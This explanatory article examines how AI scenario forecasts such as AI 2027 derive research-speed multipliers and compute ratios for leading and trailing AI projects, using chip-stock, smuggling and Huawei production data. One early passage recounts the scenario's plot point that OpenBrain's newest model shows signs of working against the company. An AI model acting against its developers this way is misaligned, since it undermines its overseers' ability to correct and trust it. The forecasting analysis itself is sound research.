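# How AI scenario forecasts turn compute shares into research speeds for leading and trailing projects

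## What the multiplier measures and what forecasts say about rivals

An AI scenario forecast describes how artificial intelligence might develop, with dates for each step. It usually gives figures for each company's computing power ("compute"), what its models can do, and how fast they improve. Many recent forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which companies use AI to do AI research, which produces better AI and speeds up progress. A forecaster who expects this loop needs to estimate the speed-up at the leading project. To know whether the leader pulls away, the forecaster also needs an estimate for the projects behind it, which is based largely on how many AI chips each side has.

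A widely read example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the middle of 2026, as the story has it, China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute and DeepCent trails OpenBrain's best models by about six months. The Chinese government then starts to merge the country's AI companies into one effort under DeepCent. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at that point. (Weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and whoever holds the file can run the model.)

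By August 2027 China has 10% of world compute, almost all of it used by DeepCent. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI gives it a research progress multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, and it moves at "half the pace of OpenBrain, mainly due to the compute deficit". When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model is working against the company, the main argument against pausing is that DeepCent is so close. The story splits at this decision into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

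DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute (a compute ratio, s, of 0.5) and does research at half OpenBrain's pace (a relative research speed, k, of 0.5), which looks like simple proportion. But 10 divided by 25 is 0.4, and whether the compute deficit is supposed to explain the 0.5 or the 0.4 depends on what the multiplier counts.

### What the multiplier counts

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a numerical supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier by a thought experiment. The leading project works for one week with its AI systems. The multiplier is the number of weeks the same project would need to make the same algorithmic progress if it could not speed up its research with any AI newer than 2024. Algorithmic progress means improvement in turning compute into capabilities. If the project would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. Neither version of the project may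 add more than a token amount of compute, perhaps 1%. The restricted version may still study models in its experiments or generate training data with them, but may not let them choose, design or code the experiments.

The multiplier measures the speed of the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so even enormous workforces produce modest multipliers. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model named Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress goes only 4 times faster. Experiments still take time to run on the chips, and each additional coder adds less than the one before.

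The multiplier is also a relative speed, comparing research with AI to research without it. It doesn't measure how much is left to discover. If human researchers had been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year, then with a multiplier of 100 the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only for a while. If humans would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI researchers at 100x would run into them after 18 to 37 days.

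And it covers algorithms only. AI also improves because companies train and run it on more chips, and in *AI 2027* each source accounts for about half of normal progress. AI research assistants do not make chip factories deliver any sooner (at least not at first), so the compute half keeps its ordinary speed while the algorithmic half accelerates:

total speed-up = ½ × multiplier + ½ × 1

A multiplier of 10 makes total progress 5.5 times as fast as normal, which the scenario rounds to "about 5x" when OpenBrain reaches that level in June 2027. A multiplier of 25 makes it 13 times as fast. If both projects kept adding chips at the normal rate, DeepCent's total progress in August, with a multiplier of 10, would be about 42% as fast as OpenBrain's, with a multiplier of 25 (5.5/13).

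Algorithms and compute are harder to separate than the formula suggests. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger training scales. If that is right, a project with fewer chips gains less from the same discovery, and the multiplier does not account for this difference.

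A rule in the appendix to the supplement matters more for the August figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier on OpenBrain's projected staff and chips, and swap in only the AI systems of the company in question. Otherwise the number would move for silly reasons. A company that dismissed its obsolete researchers would see its multiplier shoot up, because the human-only comparison would get slower while the AI stayed the same. Under this rule 10x against 25x is a comparison of DeepCent's AI with OpenBrain's, and chip stocks do not enter into it. (OpenBrain's own multiplier stood at 10 in June, two months earlier, which fits.)

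But DeepCent also has half the chips. Under the strict definition, its actual pace should therefore be below 0.4 of OpenBrain's unless some advantage offsets the shortage, but in the story it is 0.5. Either the scenario uses the multiplier more loosely than the supplement defines it, or "half" is a round number. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it means nobody can recover k by dividing one multiplier by the other.

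The supplement ties multipliers to four milestones, and forecasters now use these names well beyond the original scenario.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Handles all the coding in AI research. With 5% of its compute the company can run 30 agents per human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its best coder | 5 | March 2027 |
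| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work of AI research, including the choice of experiments | 25 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and its median researcher | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | 2,000 | December 2027 (race ending) |

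These multipliers are guesses with some structure. The 25x figure, for instance, rests mainly on small surveys of AI researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give ranges for it from single digits to above 100.

### Two uses of compute in automated research

In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, which write, test and submit code around the clock. Another 25% goes to experiments, and the rest goes to training, generating data and serving customers.

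When human researchers do the work, a company that cannot get enough chips can still hire more scientists, and a country short of chips can draw on its engineers. Automation removes that option because the researchers run on the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says in a note that once AI does the research, extra compute for running models amounts to a larger pool of researchers. A follower with the leader's model and half its chips, split the same way between copies and experiments, would therefore have 125,000 copies, half the leader's number, and run half as many experiments.

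To match OpenBrain on both counts, a follower with half of OpenBrain's compute would have to put 12% of its compute into copies and 50% into experiments. That would leave 38% for everything else, while OpenBrain has 69% of a stock twice the size. A government that cared only about the race might accept this for a few months, even though it would leave less compute for its next large training run and its customers. The ratio that matters is therefore that of usable research compute, which a forecaster cannot get from national totals alone.

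*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, relies on the scarcity of experiment compute to answer readers who thought the group's scenario had underrated China. It grants for the sake of argument that China has two to four times as much human talent, but says this "barely even registers", because in the group's own model a thousandfold larger talent pool, with every member as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25 times. That figure suggests a larger effect than the reply allows. If speed rose as a constant power of the talent pool, a fourfold increase would be worth about 1.9x, nearly enough to cancel a halved research speed. The better reply is that human headcount stops mattering much once hundreds of thousands of AI copies do most of the work, though a talent advantage could still count for something before then.

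### Which forecasts give a rival's speed

Most of the material for working out a trailing project's pace comes from three groups. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, writes detailed narratives and simulates how fast a leading project automates its research. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper by Davidson and colleagues, studies whether software improvements alone could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities. Epoch AI builds economic models of automation and collects data on who owns the world's AI chips.

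Of these, only the AI Futures Project explicitly states a trailing project's speed, in the narrative of *AI 2027*. *Why America Wins* adds that the United States would lead by three to six months through 2028, because a centralised Chinese project would have 10% of world compute against 15–20% for the leading American company.

According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 was the team's modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team made its compute forecast early and used it in the story. The takeoff forecast came later. It influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it mostly explained reasoning already built into the plot, because changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The compute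 shares of 10% and 20% therefore rest on a forecast, while "half the pace" is closer to an informed judgement that others have to reconstruct.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the group's earlier model and renames the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". It accounts for experiment compute and the growth of compute over time, which the earlier model left out, and it gives smaller speed-ups before full automation. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to December 2031. The model simulates the leading project, so estimating a follower's speed requires running it again with the follower's chips.

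Events have so far stayed closer to the old scenario than that median might suggest. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group still considers 12% a reasonable figure for China's share of compute. It cites an index on which Chinese models are about four months behind, but suspects the true gap is larger. The merger of Chinese AI companies has not happened. The AI Futures Project's newest scenario, *AI 2040*, is less useful here because it is a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay a superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

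Readers can compute a follower's speed from Forethought's papers, though the papers don't state it. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate power among whoever owns the AI chips and the algorithms, but they don't quantify what this means for rivals. They do estimate how strongly research effort feeds back into better software, which determines whether a slower project falls further behind over time.

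Epoch's GATE model covers automation across the whole economy and, as Kokotajlo and Lifland describe it, makes investment the driver of software research, so it has no counterparts to OpenBrain or DeepCent. Epoch's chip data are more useful here. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the Europe 2031 scenario, uses them to estimate China's current share of AI compute at around 11%. That estimate is based on the electric power the chips need, but older chips do less work per watt.

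### The steps of the derivation

To get from chip counts to a lead in months, a forecaster has to settle the following, in this order:

1. How much compute can each project actually use for research? The answer gives the compute ratio, s.
2. How large is the leader's multiplier, given what its AI can do?
3. What does a smaller chip stock cost the follower? This takes one estimate of how much output falls when a project runs fewer researcher copies, and another of how much it falls when those copies have fewer chips to experiment on. Together they give k for two projects with equally good AI.
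4. How good is the follower's AI? It may have trained a weaker model of its own, or it may have stolen, copied or downloaded a better one, and k changes accordingly.
5. How far apart are the projects at the start, and how long does the difference in speed last? From these and k follows the lead, the calendar time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now.

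## Estimating how much compute each project can use

DeepCent is fictional and China has not merged its AI companies, so a forecaster cannot look up how many chips such a project has. The estimate has to come from a multiplication:

usable compute = world stock of AI chips × national share × fraction gathered in one project × fraction that works well

Dividing the follower's estimated usable compute by the leader's gives the compute ratio, s. The world stock of compute is the same for both projects, so it cancels out. An error in estimating it changes how many researcher copies each project is predicted to run, but doesn't change s. A 20% error in any of the follower's other three factors changes s by 20%.

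### The numbers behind AI 2027

The scenario's chip figures come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a different document from the Europe 2031 supplement of the same name. Dean counts chips in H100-equivalents. One is the rated processing power of an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, so a newer chip with two and a half times that power counts as 2.5.

Dean estimates that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. In the forecast, this stock grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, to 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips get about 1.35 times better for a given area of silicon, and factories make about 1.65 times as many of them. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, limit production. Silicon wafers are plentiful by comparison.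 In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the market.

Dean uses OpenAI to represent the leading project and forecasts that its share of world compute will grow from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, when it would have 20 million H100-equivalents. The 20% figure is the top of the range in Dean's summary, which gives the two or three largest companies 15–20% each. According to the AI Futures Project, the United States has about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, so a leader with 20% of the world's compute would control only slightly more than a quarter of the American stock.

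China's share of world compute stays at about 13% in the forecast, but the fraction of it that goes to developing advanced general AI rises to 90% as the companies merge. That comes to about 12% of the world's compute, or 12 million H100-equivalents. Dean puts the starting fraction at 20% in one place and 40% in another. This discrepancy doesn't affect the final figure, but it does affect how much merging China has to do in three years.

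Dean doesn't include a factor for chips that work badly, so s is 12/20, or 0.6. The scenario's narrative and *Why America Wins* use different pairs of compute shares.

| Source | Leader's share of world compute | Follower's share | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 20% | 12% | 0.6 |
| AI Futures Project, 2027 | 15–20% | 10% | 0.5–0.67 |
| *AI 2027*, with American companies' chips pooled | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |

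In *Why America Wins*, China has 15% of the world's chips and concentrates two-thirds of them (10% of the world's total) in one project, instead of 90%. Estimates of s from people who worked on the same scenario therefore range from 0.5 to 0.67, and a follower at the top of that range has a third more chips than one at the bottom.

The last row comes from the slowdown ending, where the US government gives OpenBrain the chips of its American competitors. On paper there are enough of them, since Dean's end-of-2027 shares for OpenAI, xAI and the advanced AI work at Google and Meta add up to 54%, before counting Anthropic. Pooling these chips cuts s from 0.5 to 0.2, even though China keeps all of its own.

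### Why concentration matters as much as the national total

The AI Futures Project estimates that America has five times China's compute, yet the scenario gives DeepCent half as much as OpenBrain, because American chips stay divided among rival companies and many other users while China puts nearly all of its compute into one project. Before any merger, the ratio s is much lower. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute in 2025, about 7% of China's total, and OpenAI had 5–10%, so s was between 0.1 and 0.2.

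The fraction of China's compute that one project will control is also harder to forecast than China's share of world compute. Estimates of China's share run from about 5% to 15%, a factor of three. One project's fraction of that could be anything from DeepSeek's 7% to Dean's 90%, a factor of about thirteen, and it depends on a political decision in Beijing.

A more recent comparison of actual companies, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), also gives a low figure. It puts the national advantage at 9 to 1 and a leading American lab's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1, which makes s about 0.29. Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down, and first addresses the objection that China might pool its chips while the US cannot. The AI Futures Project assumes this combination in its forecast and calls it conservative. If China merges its projects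 more slowly than the scenario assumes, or American companies merge too, the American advantage grows.

Merging projects on paper would leave their chips in separate places. Researcher copies and small experiments can run in scattered data centres, but a large training run needs chips with fast connections between them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the number, type and size of the cooling units to work out how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the buildings could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is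 about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. A Chinese project with Dean's 12 million H100-equivalents would need about 150 sites the size of Horinger, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

### Chips that do less than their rating

H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated performance. DeepCent's stock would be a mixture of Nvidia chips of different ages, some of them smuggled, and Chinese chips, mostly from Huawei's Ascend series. A project gets less usable compute from such a mixture than the chips' combined rating.

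Part of the loss comes from networking. Cottier and Bye rate the Ascend 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5, so Huawei has to connect more than three chips to match one B200 or B300. Chips working on the same model spend some time passing data to each other.

Software is probably the larger problem. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented compared with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. DeepSeek's plans fit this expectation. TechNode (2026) reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, but currently has no plans to train on them.

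Older chips are also at a greater disadvantage on some tasks than on others. Running a model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from its memory, but H100-equivalents don't measure this. Dean expects the leader to run its researcher copies on specialised in-house chips with twice the memory bandwidth of an H100 for the same processing power. A follower with half the leader's processing power, all of it in chips like the H100, could still do half as many experiments as the leader, but could run only about a quarter as many copies of the same model at the same speed. Chips already on the market show a similar trend. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its processing power grew 2.6 times.

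If a Chinese project loses a quarter of its compute to such problems, an s of 0.5 becomes 0.38 and an s of 0.6 becomes 0.45. This discount should not include manufacturing costs. The AI Futures Project notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a server system built to compete with Nvidia's, needs around twice the wafer and memory area for the same performance. China therefore gets fewer chips for its money, but a count of the chips in China already reflects that.

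*AI 2027* compares DeepCent's 10% compute share with OpenBrain's 20% six months after the theft of Agent-2, and applies no discount. This makes sense if DeepCent uses the stolen model to improve its software. Much of that work might take only a month or so, because AI coders are good at rewriting code for a particular chip and measuring whether it runs faster. But better code cannot give a chip more memory or a faster connection, so some of the discount would remain.

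### The shares against 2026 data

Dean's forecast of the world stock has held up well. It was 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Stanford University's AI Index gives 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to use, about 16 million of those were running. Sales are now a little ahead of the forecast. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued through 2027, the world would have around 135 million H100-equivalents instead of the forecast 100 million. The larger stock would speed up both projects and leave s unchanged.

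Dean's forecast also came close for the leading company, which it put at 9% of world compute in late 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of the year, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the researchers converted OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre power into chips by assuming that OpenAI had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gave 1.64 million.

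Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, however. Epoch's median estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million, but the range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. Anthropic had about 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The five together had about 6.1 million.

These totals include compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so s may differ for research compute alone.

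The leader's share should keep rising for a while. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled, according to Epoch AI. Two more years at those rates would raise its share from about 9% of all chips sold to between 15% and 16%, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range.

The data and the forecast differ on China's share. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about one million H100-equivalents, and their share has been falling. Dean gave 13% and *Why America Wins* gave 15%. Estimates of the US compute advantage over China have also grown. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it at ten to one in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, twice the ratio in the group's earlier article. But Epoch's 5%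 leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and there are many of both.

### Export controls, smuggled chips and rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In the formula, these restrictions mainly lower China's national share. They also raise prices. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies paid about 60% more for compute than they would have without the controls. Chinese companies were also spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. Spending a quarter as much at 1.6 times the price buys about 16% as much compute, which is why the group expected the five-to-one gap to last.

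The amount of compute that gets past export controls is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range alone can change which side is ahead. Suppose China had merged its AI companies at the end of 2025 and gathered 90% of its compute in one project. With the median estimate for smuggling, the project would have had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to OpenAI's 1.74 million, an s of almost 0.9. With the low estimate s would have been about 0.7, and with the high one about 1.4. (Some of the Chinese chips in this count were probably still waiting for installation, so these figures are slightly generous to China.)

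By the end of 2027 the same merger would achieve less, because the leader's compute is growing faster than the world stock. Epoch estimates from customs data that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States. Adding the median smuggling estimate to the ownership figure gives China a little over 8%. If China's share stays between 8% and 10% and a merged project gets 90% of it, while OpenAI reaches 15% to 16%, s is about 0.5 to 0.6. This is within the scenario's range, but only because both shares are lower than the scenario assumed, and only if China merges its projects.

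Newer evidence on smuggling points to the upper part of Epoch's range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, this would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though the figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts their use of foreign cloud services at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would add two or three percentage points to China's share of world compute. Dean's higher figure for China already includes a similar adjustment, since it counts about half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world" as Chinese use.

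Forecasters should be careful about counting rented chips in a race, because DeepCent could hardly run stolen weights on servers that an American company controls, and governments can cut off access. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology in November 2026.

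Looser export controls could raise s more than rented chips do. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips from the United States to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so three million would be 7.5% of the 40 million H100-equivalents that Dean expected at the end of 2026, enough to nearly double China's share.

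### Huawei's own production

Some readers objected, with some justification, that AI 2027's compute forecast ignores Chinese manufacturing. Dean calculates the world total from TSMC's wafers and packaging and from the memory that SK Hynix and its competitors make, without including Huawei. Dean mentions Chinese production only in a few sentences about who owns the chips, where it is projected to grow but remain about three years behind Nvidia in quality. There is no separate estimate of what Chinese factories can make, so the nearly constant Chinese share rests on Dean's judgement that smuggling and domestic production will together keep up with the rest of the world.

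The AI Futures Project replied that its estimate for China does include Huawei's chips. Huawei's best chips depended on wafers from TSMC, which it could get only by smuggling if controls were tightened. SMIC, the Chinese company trying to replace those wafers, had lower yields and worse performance. To catch up fully, it would need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has built. The group expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America kept enforcing its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well.

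Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is the main limit, and without foreign memory Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

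So leaving Huawei out changed the world total by a few percent at most. It affects the Chinese total more, because in 2025, after official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance. The AI Futures Project's reply is about an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, but the group agrees that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s.

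## Setting the leader's multiplier

How quickly the leader improves its algorithms depends on what its AI can do as well as on its share of chips. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises from 5 at the superhuman coder milestone to 25, 250 and 2,000 at the three later milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 5 by listing the ways cheap, fast coding would help a research team, and the 25 mainly by asking researchers. For the two larger figures, they estimated how far the best human researchers outperform ordinary ones and assumed that AI would keep improving in the same way beyond the best humans.

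The multiplier rises exponentially between milestones, so an AI halfway from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher gets a multiplier of about 11 (the square root of 5 × 25) instead of the linear midpoint of 15. The figure of 11 is close to the 10 that OpenBrain has in June 2027.

### The superhuman coder: 5x

In AI software research, a superhuman coder carries out the experiments, including writing the code and monitoring the runs, while human scientists still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding itself would go about 100 times faster. Experiments take as long to run as before, so most of the benefit comes from using the plentiful coding labour to get more out of scarce chips.

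The largest listed gain comes from moving chips between projects. A company today might give its most valuable project a fifth of its chips. Giving that project all of them might make it only 1.5 times faster, because the extra chips would sit idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote code. Once coding takes almost no time, the same move would make the project about five times faster, so temporarily giving all the chips to the most urgent work becomes worthwhile.

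| Effect of cheap, fast coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Chips can go to the most urgent project | 1.5–3x |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2–2x |
| Less compute goes to waste, because agents catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early | 1.2–2x |
| Each experiment can test more things at once | 1.1–1.5x |
| The agents are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8–1x |
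| Combined | 5.8x |

All of these ranges are guesses. The 90% range for the total, 3.4 to 10, holds only if the errors in the five guesses are independent, but someone who overrates one of these gains may well overrate the rest. The low ends of the five ranges multiply to 1.9 and the high ends to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the calculated range.

They settled on 5 because some of the considerations they had left out would raise the estimate and others would lower it. A superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, and it could build richer training environments. But the time humans spend thinking and planning might limit research sooner than expected, and the same kind of list gives an implausibly high figure for the next milestone.

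The AI Futures Project's newer model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, in large part because its speed-ups before full automation are smaller, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced it. Lifland told AXRP that in the newer model even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by a factor of only about 15. A multiplier of 5 for a very large but finite amount of coding labour is compatible with that ceiling.

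### The superhuman AI researcher: 25x

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments, and has the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the resulting multiplier in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the 417 by extending the list of factors they made for the superhuman coder. The company could move chips around even more flexibly (1.5–3x), catch flawed designs and stop runs earlier (1.5–3x), find more ways to use small experiments (1.5–3x) and test more in each of them (1.1–1.5x). Its research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, would improve because many more researchers would think about each choice (2–8x) and each would be better at it (1.5–5x). Shared blind spots would slow research more than before (0.3–1x). Multiplying these guesses together, and then by the coder's 5x, gives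 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. They set the result aside because it "feels too high".

#### Starting from a human staff

The estimate of 26 starts with OpenBrain's human researchers and changes one thing at a time. First, everyone works 30 times faster while the number of chips stays the same. The researchers now have a thirtieth as much compute for each subjective hour of work. The speed-up is therefore 30 times the fraction of their normal progress they could make with a thirtieth of their chips.

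To estimate that fraction, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls about how research speed would change with more or less compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that research would be between 1.2 and 2 times as fast with ten times the compute. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it.

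Only the 0.6 directly affects the calculation. It comes from six answers by five people, one of whom answered separately for theoretical and empirical work. The answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. These people probably needed less compute than researchers at leading AI companies do, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure to 0.4. They then extended it from a tenfold cut in compute to a thirtyfold one. Thirty is 10 to the power of 1.48, so the remaining fraction is 0.4 to the power of 1.48.

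The published answer, 0.22, is a slip. The correct value is 0.26, and the speed-up from this step is about 7.7 instead of 7.

Next, the company gets 30 times as many researchers. Because chips are the bottleneck, the gain is much less than thirtyfold. The extra researchers can monitor every run, think more about each design, debate the results, and work on theory and other topics that need few experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland brainstormed what the extra labour could do and estimated a gain of 3x, with a range of 1.5 to 6.

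In the next step, everyone becomes as good as the company's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. The median of the eight answers was 6.25x, while Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4x. Because a real company already has some excellent people, they assumed that going from the actual mix to all-best would capture half of this gain. They halved it on a multiplicative scale by taking the square root of 6.25, which gives 2.5x.

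Finally, the AIs are mostly copies of each other, so the company loses the variety of views that a human staff has. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this loss multiplies progress by roughly 0.5, with a range of about 0.25 to 0.95.

| Change to the company | Factor | Running total as published | With the slip corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 (corrected: 7.7) | 7 | 7.7 |
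| 30 times as many researchers | 3 | 21 | 23 |
| All as good as the best | 2.5 | 52 | 58 |
| Less diversity | about 0.5 | 26 | 29 |

The slip matters little compared with the other uncertainties. Without the reduction from 0.6 to 0.4, the first step would give 14x and the final figure would be about 52. With the lowest answer in the poll, 0.2, the final figure would be about 10. The two forecasters also disagree on whether to adjust for AIs not sleeping. Lifland would raise the first step from 7 to about 10, which would bring the total to 37. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7, partly because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking.

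#### Asking researchers about the whole company

The estimate of 24 uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The company's supply of chips for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have extra chips to run the copies. The interviewers then asked how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take three, ten or thirty years.

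One researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, and another thought 60 years of progress would take three. The five researchers' answers for the shortest period each considered correspond to speed-ups of 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Using the ten-year answers from the three researchers who gave them barely changes this mean.

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the interviewees' estimate of 5 in two ways. The question was about all AI progress, half of which comes from adding chips, so they doubled the estimate to get the speed-up for algorithms alone. (Strictly, the multiplier for algorithms should be 9, since ½ × 9 + ½ = 5.) They also multiplied by 2.5, because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary employees rather than the best ones. The result is 24, with a 90% range of 5 to 112.

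Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the estimates of 26 and 24 were so close, and they chose 25 mainly for that reason. But both estimates use the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, so an error in that factor would shift both in the same direction and they would still agree. Replacing copies of every employee with copies of the best few should also reduce diversity at the company somewhat in both calculations, but only the estimate of 26 includes a deduction for this. The same deduction would lower the interview estimate from 24 to about 12.

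The interviewees were also a small group whom the interviewers knew through professional networks. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress. Most of them said the main obstacle to going faster was the time experiments take to run.

#### What the interviews suggest about lists of gains

The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speed, such as experiments without bugs, better designs, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. The answers varied widely. For better allocation, one researcher estimated a 5% speedup and another estimated a speedup of 10 to 100 times. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each person's separate estimates, the average multiplier was 14, nearly three times the 5 that the same people gave when asked about overall progress.

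This is a better reason to distrust the 417 than the feeling that it is too high. People who rate gains one by one probably count some of them twice, or forget that one improvement leaves less for the next to fix. (The comparison is loose, because many of the separate answers concerned only the experimental part of a project.)

The superhuman coder's 5x has the same problem, since it comes entirely from a list of this kind. If that list overestimates the speedup as much as the interviewees' lists did, the 5.8 falls to about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland have no survey about the coder to check the list against, so the 5x is less well supported than the 25x, even though it describes a less extreme situation.

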